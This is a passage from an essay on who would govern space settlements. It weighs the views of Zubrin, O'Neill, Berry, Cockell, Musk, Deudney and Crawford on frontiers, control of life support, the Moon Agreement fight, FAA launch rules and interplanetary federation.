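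#### Abundance without a frontier

Arnhart would drop Turner's frontier thesis and keep Zubrin's argument about invention. He draws on the historian David Potter, who wrote in 1954 that the frontier was only one form of American abundance, and that industry and engineering had opened up new resources just as rich. Arnhart's example is genetically engineered crops, which Zubrin's plans for Martian farming rely on and which Americans developed a century after their frontier closed. Kelly Weinersmith replied that Zubrin considers the frontier necessary for the freedom that makes invention possible. Arnhart agreed that this is Zubrin's view, but thinks it is mistaken.

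The difficulty is plainer in *The Case for Space* (2019), where Zubrin repeats the frontier argument and attacks a 1971 claim by the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the physicist John Holdren that humanity, like bacteria in a dish, must eventually reach the limits of a finite planet. He answers that the Earth has unlimited resources as long as people are free to create them. If so, people can be rich without Mars. He still wants it partly because the belief in limits will have "the appearance of self-evident truth" while people have only one planet. Mars would then help persuade people that resources are not limited, but better and cheaper technology on Earth might also do that.

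### Berry's attack on O'Neill

The poet and farmer Wendell Berry thought belief in abundance was itself the danger. He wrote in CoEvolution Quarterly's *Comments on O'Neill's Space Colonies*. Brand, the magazine's editor, had invited notable people to respond to O'Neill in the winter of 1975–76, and slightly more of them opposed space colonies than supported them.

Berry thought the frontier had taught Americans to ruin one place and move on to the next, because "humans are destructive in proportion to their supposition of abundance." Zubrin believes that a sense of limits turns people into enemies, while Berry believed that accepting limits would teach people to live with one another. There are historical examples for both views, since countries have fought over scarce land and have also wasted land they thought was endless.

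Berry's political objection is harder to answer. O'Neill professed "a deep suspicion of governments" but wanted about $100 billion of public money. In letters to Brand, printed in CoEvolution Quarterly's *The Debate Sharpens* (1976), Berry argued that any such project would enlarge the government and the corporations, and that people with moderate and low incomes would pay for it. He also asked how anyone could become freer by living inside a machine and depending on it completely. In *Debate A*, the inventor Steve Baer predicted a frontier for "technicians and other obedient personnel."

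Brand replied that a large central government had been sufficient for a space program but was not necessary. He pointed to Spacelab, a laboratory that several European countries were building together. SpaceX is now a better example than Spacelab, although NASA's contracts helped it grow and Berry distrusted corporations as much as governments.

Brand had misgivings too. A NASA planner had shown him a list of possible future satellites, which included a border surveillance system and a radio network for city police. He was horrified, because he thought that people with nowhere to hide cannot really invent anything. Zubrin makes much the same point about the police. But the space industry, which would carry some people away from the police, also launches satellites that help the police watch everyone else.

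O'Neill did not answer Berry by name in the *Omni* interview, but Davis asked him about the common complaint that space colonies were a way to avoid problems on Earth. He replied that people make any problem harder when they limit the answers they will consider. For example, industries that burn fuel could move into space and run on sunlight. This is a fair answer on pollution, but it does not address Berry's fear about power, because having more sources of energy would not help residents remove a bad government.

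### Who controls the air

The astrobiologist Charles Cockell has argued, in essays he began publishing in 2008, that dependence on machines threatens liberty in space settlements generally. An American pioneer who disliked the local authorities could move on and expect to find air and water. A settler on Mars must get oxygen from equipment that somebody else probably runs, and whoever runs it can threaten everyone without an army. Even honest officials have a reason to be strict, because one careless or malicious person could kill a whole town. They can defend searches, surveillance and limits on protest as safety measures.

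If the police on Earth are too far away to interfere with a free settlement, as Zubrin argues, then Earth's police, courts and reporters are also too far away to help the victims of a tyrannical one.

O'Neill's plan offers a better escape than Zubrin's, at least in its later stages. In 1974 O'Neill imagined thousands of habitats about 200 kilometers apart. People would travel between them in simple cabins without engines, launched by an electric motor and stopped by a cable at the other end. He expected families to be able to afford their own cabins. People who disliked their government could move to a neighboring habitat, if both habitats allowed it. The first settlers on Mars would have one town and perhaps nowhere else to go.

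Cockell's remedy is to design settlements in ways that protect liberty. A settlement could have several oxygen plants under different owners, so that no single group could cut off the supply. This would cost more than one large plant, and a company or government that paid for the first town would have little reason to give up control unless required to.

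## How much regulation and central control would the advocates accept?

Cockell's separate oxygen plants would require a law, so even settlers who want to be left alone need someone to make rules. O'Neill, Zubrin and Musk disagree about who should make them.

### O'Neill's public program

O'Neill accepted the most government involvement, at least at the start. In a 1975 talk posted on the National Space Society's website, he judged that five or six nations or groups of nations could each build Island One alone. He preferred a joint program because it might ease world tensions. The first builders, he said, could then afford to give poor countries cheap energy and space colonies of their own. He admitted that nations would not share the benefits equally at first.

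O'Neill wanted to avoid a "systematic global arrangement, with tight constraints" for sharing out limited resources. A joint construction program differed because countries would join it by choice and the colonies would be "eventually independent." But he did not explain in the talk how a colony would become independent, or who would decide that it was ready. Governments that had spent $100 billion might keep finding reasons to delay independence.

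In *Statehood in Space*, a series for the L5 Society's magazine, O'Neill's follower Bosshardt (1986) suggested using the Northwest Ordinance of 1787 as a model. The ordinance set out how American frontier territories could become states. Settlers got an elected legislature once they had 5,000 free adult men, and could apply for statehood at 60,000 free inhabitants. By that standard, Island One would be far too small for statehood, while O'Neill's full-size habitat would qualify once full. With Zubrin's 100 immigrants a year, a settlement would take about a century to qualify.

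Bosshardt expected democracy to suffer in the first settlements, which would be poor, tightly disciplined and dependent on Earth. He wanted to keep this from becoming permanent. With a population test, settlers would at least know when their sponsor's control had to end.

### The fight over the Moon Agreement

O'Neill's supporters were much warier of the United Nations than of their own government. In 1979 a UN committee finished the Moon Agreement, which also covers the other bodies of the Solar System. Under Article 11, the Moon and its resources are "the common heritage of mankind." Nobody may own the surface, the ground beneath it or resources "in place." The parties promise to set up an international regime to govern mining when it is about to become feasible. One aim is "equitable sharing" of the benefits, with special consideration for developing countries and those that contributed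 to exploration.

Article 11 of the Moon Agreement does not forbid mining, and its ban on owning resources "in place" may still allow people to own what they dig up. The L5 Society worried about the rules that had not yet been written. O'Neill's plan depended on lunar mining, and investors could not know what share a future regime would take or whether it would let them mine at all.

According to Michaud, members also feared for settlers' freedom. Keith Henson complained that the treaty authorized "warrantless searches." Article 15 does let parties inspect one another's stations after giving reasonable notice, but the United States had accepted a similar rule in 1967, in Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty.

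The society's board was divided over the Moon Agreement. The science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle reportedly thought it could not be defeated, and the international lawyer Edward Finch favored it. The board voted to fight it and hired Leigh Ratiner, a Washington lawyer who was already lobbying against seabed-mining rules in the draft Law of the Sea treaty. Ratiner had told Carolyn Henson that about $100,000 would be enough to defeat the agreement, and the campaign cost less than that.

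Members telephoned and wrote to Congress while Ratiner and a few young volunteers briefed congressional staff. Ratiner also drafted a letter for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee to send to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. Two of the committee's members, Frank Church and Jacob Javits, wrote to Vance that November urging him not to sign the text, which the American delegate at the UN had just voted for. The State Department suspended action, and the United States has never signed.

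Michaud doubts that the society was the main cause. He thinks Ratiner and the members of Congress opposed the treaty mainly to protect seabed mining, and that the treaty had little organized support. Thomas Heppenheimer, who wrote a popular book on space colonies, said that L5 "was the tail on a very large dog." The Soviet Union, which had no L5 Society, also never signed. The treaty came into force in 1984, but fewer than 20 countries belong to it, and none of them has launched astronauts on its own rockets.

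The campaign's ideas lasted. In 2015 Congress gave American companies the right to own what they mine in space. Scott Pace, an opponent of the Moon Agreement, ran the staff of the White House's National Space Council from 2017 to 2020. A National Space Society book review links him to both the L5 Society and its successor. In April 2020 President Trump signed an order that rejected the Moon Agreement and the idea that space is a global commons.

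The National Space Society wants some additional law. Its *Roadmap to Space Settlement* calls for legal protection of property rights, so that investors and settlers can take financial risks, and for land grants or similar incentives.

### Zubrin's competing settlements

Zubrin also wants governments to protect property. In *The Case for Mars* he argued that people could trade Martian land now if a powerful country such as the United States registered claims to it. He pointed out that speculators had traded land in Kentucky long before settlers arrived. American customs officers could enforce the claims without any police going to Mars, by charging a punitive tariff on goods made with material taken in defiance of a claim. He compared such claims to patents, which create property in ideas without making the government sovereign over ideas.

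Other countries could reply that granting title to Martian land amounts to national appropriation, which Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids. The tariff would also work only while people on Mars needed to trade with Americans. A settler's title would therefore depend on the US government until Mars became self-sufficient, and might be worth little afterward.

Zubrin trusts companies more than governments to build things. At a Cato Institute forum on *The Case for Space*, he said that a government panel had expected a heavy rocket to take at least 12 years and $36 billion. SpaceX developed Falcon Heavy in six years for less than $1 billion. The comparison somewhat overstates SpaceX's advantage, because the company made Falcon Heavy by joining three Falcon 9 boosters, and NASA had helped pay for Falcon 9. Berin Szóka, a technology lawyer who spoke at the same event, agreed that companies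 need defending against regulatory obstacles. But he expected national security to keep governments involved, and thought nobody could predict which space businesses would make money.

Zubrin's *The New World on Mars* (2024) is about how settlers might live and govern themselves. According to Simberg's review in The New Atlantis, *There Is a Planet B*, Zubrin hopes that Martians will extend the traditional rights to life, self-defense, property, worship and speech, and improve on the right to immigrate and emigrate.

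He relies on competition to protect these rights. The planetary scientist Ian Crawford reports in *Brightening the Skies* (2022) that Zubrin has argued tyranny is unlikely in space because few people would choose to move to a tyrannical colony. Competition protects people who are still deciding where to go, but not children born in a colony or workers who cannot pay to leave. Cockell added that a totalitarian government on Earth could found a colony itself. Simberg notes that nobody knows whether people raised in Martian gravity could function on Earth, so some might be physically unable to leave.

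#### Microbes

Zubrin strongly opposes much of planetary protection, the set of rules against carrying microbes between worlds. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to avoid "harmful contamination" of celestial bodies and to avoid harming the Earth with material they bring back.

Zubrin argues that quarantining Martian samples is pointless because, by his figure, about 500 kilograms of Martian rock already fall to Earth each year as meteorites. He adds that germs evolve together with their hosts, so a Martian microbe would be no better at infecting people than Dutch elm disease. These are fair reasons to think the risk is small. But a meteorite is usually exposed to radiation in space for a very long time, while a ship could bring fresh soil to Earth in six months and shelter it on the way.

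Settlement would contaminate Mars more than it would contaminate the Earth. A town would leak microbes constantly, and if they spread before anyone had searched for native life, scientists might struggle to tell which organisms were Martian. Genetic tests could probably distinguish them, unless life on the two planets is related. Banning all contamination would mean banning towns, so settlers and scientists would have to agree on which places to leave alone and for how long.

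### Musk and the regulators

Musk complains more about launch licenses than about treaties. In January 2021 he wrote that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, had rules designed for a handful of expendable rockets a year, and that under those rules "humanity will never get to Mars." In September 2024, while waiting for permission to fly its fifth Starship test, SpaceX complained that the paperwork for a launch took longer than building the rocket. The FAA approved the flight in October, weeks earlier than it had predicted.

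Launch rules protect people who have not agreed to the risks, so a person can support self-government on Mars and still want rockets that fly over Florida to be checked. The first full Starship test, in April 2023, wrecked its launch pad and scattered debris around the site. In early 2025, two Starships broke up over the Caribbean, and airliners had to change course.

American policy has since moved toward Musk's view. In August 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14335, which directed agencies to speed up or eliminate environmental reviews and other obstacles for commercial space companies. On July 28, 2026, the FAA proposed a rule that would let it waive requirements under 13 federal statutes. *FAA seeks to ease environmental reviews for commercial space launches* (Pawlyk, 2026) reported that the administration saw "red tape" as an obstacle to winning a new space race. *The US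 government wants to bypass environmental laws for commercial launches* (Howell, 2026) linked the proposal to a backlog in demand for space missions.

*FAA Environmental Waivers Raise Community Concerns* (Jones, 2026) explains that the FAA could waive a requirement only if it found the requirement unnecessary for public health and safety, the safety of property, and national security or foreign policy. It would also have to consult the head of the agency concerned. The list does not include wildlife and habitats, which many environmental laws are meant to protect.

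In October the US Department of Transportation announced five more proposed rules in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions*. They would let companies apply electronically and submit three safety analyses as one. In November the department announced another three in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space*, including one that would define when a company doesn't have to be able to abort a flight. The public can comment on the three November proposals until December 9, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026). The only final rule in the two announcements makes minor technical corrections, but the department plans a major overhaul in 2027.

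All these rules concern launch and reentry. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires the government to supervise an American town on another world, but no American agency is clearly responsible for doing so. In the 2025 order, Trump asked the Commerce Department to propose a way to authorize such new activities.

### A free planet with one shipping line

In 2016 Musk said that Mars would most likely be a direct democracy, with people voting on laws themselves, because he thought this would leave less room for corruption. He also wanted laws to be easier to remove than to pass. A law might need 60% of the vote to pass, but just over 40% could repeal it at any time. Every law would also expire after a set period. MacAskill, who wants to delay widespread settlement, also favors space laws that expire. Musk's voting rule would let a large minority repeal any law, including one that required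 the oxygen supply to have several owners.

SpaceX has put a claim about who governs Mars into its contract for Starlink, its satellite internet service. Coverage Critic's *Starlink's Terms Of Service & Mars* (2020) quotes the terms for test users, who had to "recognize Mars as a free planet" over which "no Earth-based government has authority or sovereignty." Under the terms, settlers would resolve disputes through "self-governing principles." SpaceX kept the clause in its American terms after the test period ended.

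Salmeri (2020), in *No, Mars is not a free planet, no matter what SpaceX says*, rejects the clause's claim that Mars is a free planet. The clause is partly right about sovereignty, because no country can own Mars under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, but it is wrong about authority. The treaty requires the United States to supervise what its companies do there, and SpaceX's customers cannot release the government from that duty by accepting an internet contract.

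Under the same 2020 terms, California law governs disputes on the Moon, as it does for customers on Earth. Musk now plans to build a lunar city first, so his first settlers would not be on a "free planet" even by SpaceX's own wording.

Votes would also matter less if one company owned the ships, the houses and the jobs. Starbase, Texas, is a small existing example. In May 2025 residents around SpaceX's launch site there voted 212 to 6 to make the area a city. Most of them were connected to the company, and a SpaceX vice president became mayor unopposed. Residents who fall out with SpaceX can drive away and appeal to state and federal courts. Settlers on Mars would depend on SpaceX to leave, so self-government there would need at least a second shipping company or a guaranteed right to passage home.

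### Deudney's case against settlement

The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks independence would make settlements more dangerous. In *Dark Skies* (2020) he argues that people should put off settling space for at least several centuries. As Crawford explains, Deudney still wants more space science, more satellites that check compliance with arms-control and environmental agreements, and protection against asteroids.

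His argument starts with many settlements and no government above them. They would compete for resources and fear one another, as countries do on Earth. They would also have a new weapon, because people who can push an asteroid away from a planet can push one toward it. Over a long period, settlers might evolve or redesign themselves into beings who felt little sympathy for humans.

Rivalry in space would then change politics on Earth. Deudney believes that nuclear weapons, climate change and engineered pandemics almost certainly require some form of world government. If everyone lived on Earth, that government would have no outside enemies to arm against. With armed rivals on other worlds, it would have to concentrate power and could become totalitarian. Deudney expects the rivalry to give its rulers an excuse for despotism, and so disagrees with Zubrin, who expects a frontier to keep people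 on Earth free. Deudney also agrees with Cockell that conditions in space favor tyranny inside the settlements.

*Not so dark skies*, a reply in The Space Review from a supporter of settlement, disputes the argument about asteroids as weapons. It argues that hitting the Earth with an asteroid takes far more precision than making one miss. An attacker might wait centuries for an asteroid in a suitable orbit and would have to start pushing it years ahead, while astronomers watched. Nuclear weapons are smaller, more accurate and easier to hide. The reply concedes that a large asteroid-mining industry could eventually make such attacks practical.

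This weakens one of Deudney's examples more than his argument. If nuclear weapons work better than asteroids, hostile worlds can use them instead. The reply is stronger where it compares futures with and without settlements, which Deudney does not do for each threat. A nuclear war could happen on Earth either way, but self-sufficient settlements might survive it. The reply also points out that Britain and France faced threats much like those facing the countries that became totalitarian. *Book review* (2023), by the blogger Bayesian Investor, a self-described adversary of Deudney, adds that Deudney offers little support for thinking his own policies would turn out better.

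Zubrin reviewed the book with contempt. In an excerpt on PJ Media, he mocks technical errors, such as a claim that objects in Earth orbit have a temperature of 300 degrees Centigrade. These errors are embarrassing, but they don't affect whether armed and independent settlements would threaten one another. His claim that settlers will choose free colonies is more relevant, though it addresses only tyranny inside a settlement and not war between free ones.

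### Crawford's federation

Crawford supports settlement but agrees with Deudney that an ungoverned expansion would be dangerous. He proposes an interplanetary federation, in which each settlement runs its own affairs and a shared government handles matters that none can manage alone. Settlements would belong to it from their founding, so they would not become rivals of the Earth. The federation would also guarantee settlers' rights against local rulers. In the shorter term, he suggests stronger UN oversight and a world space agency.

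Crawford's model is the United States, which added 37 states to the original 13 and has fought one war among them. In reply to Zubrin, he argues that most immigrants to America moved to a country that already had a stable government and legal protections. They might have been less eager to come, he says, if New York and New Jersey had been at war.

The American example is less reassuring than Crawford suggests. Under the US Constitution, Southern states held millions of people in slavery and later kept most Black citizens from voting. Even one civil war could be catastrophic if both sides could destroy whole worlds. Crawford's federation also depends on a world government that does not exist, though he thinks one could develop alongside settlement over the next century or so. He does not want to wait several centuries for perfect institutions, because people might miss their chance to settle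 the Solar System.

### Why the order matters

Rules get harder to enforce as people move farther away. Crawford thinks the Solar System is small enough for one federation, because a radio message can reach even Pluto in about five hours, far less time than a letter needed to cross the United States in 1787.

But his comparison covers only messages. In 1787 soldiers or a judge could travel at roughly the same speed as a letter. Officials bound for Mars might have to wait up to 26 months for a launch window and then travel for six months, so a local ruler could ignore an order for more than two and a half years before anyone arrived to enforce it. A radio message would take more than four years to reach the nearest star, and a ship traveling at a tenth of the speed of light would take over 40. O'Neill's habitats near the Earth would be the easiest to govern, since officials could reach them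 within days.

Deudney and the supporters of a long reflection conclude that people should agree on rules before they spread into space. Zubrin concludes the opposite, because he wants settlers out of reach of the old world's police.

Bosshardt gave a reason to doubt that early rules would last. In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed to divide the New World, with the Pope's backing, but the British, French and Dutch ignored the agreement. He also thought nobody could foresee conditions in a distant settlement, so he wanted flexible laws. A short list of rules, such as a guaranteed right to leave and a ban on moving asteroids in secret, would be easier to keep than a detailed code.

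Governments could enforce such a list most easily at the start, while every settler must leave from Earth and a country can make the rules a condition of the launch license. Launch licenses would not give them the same control over settlers who set out from a self-sufficient Mars, because those settlers would not need to launch from Earth.
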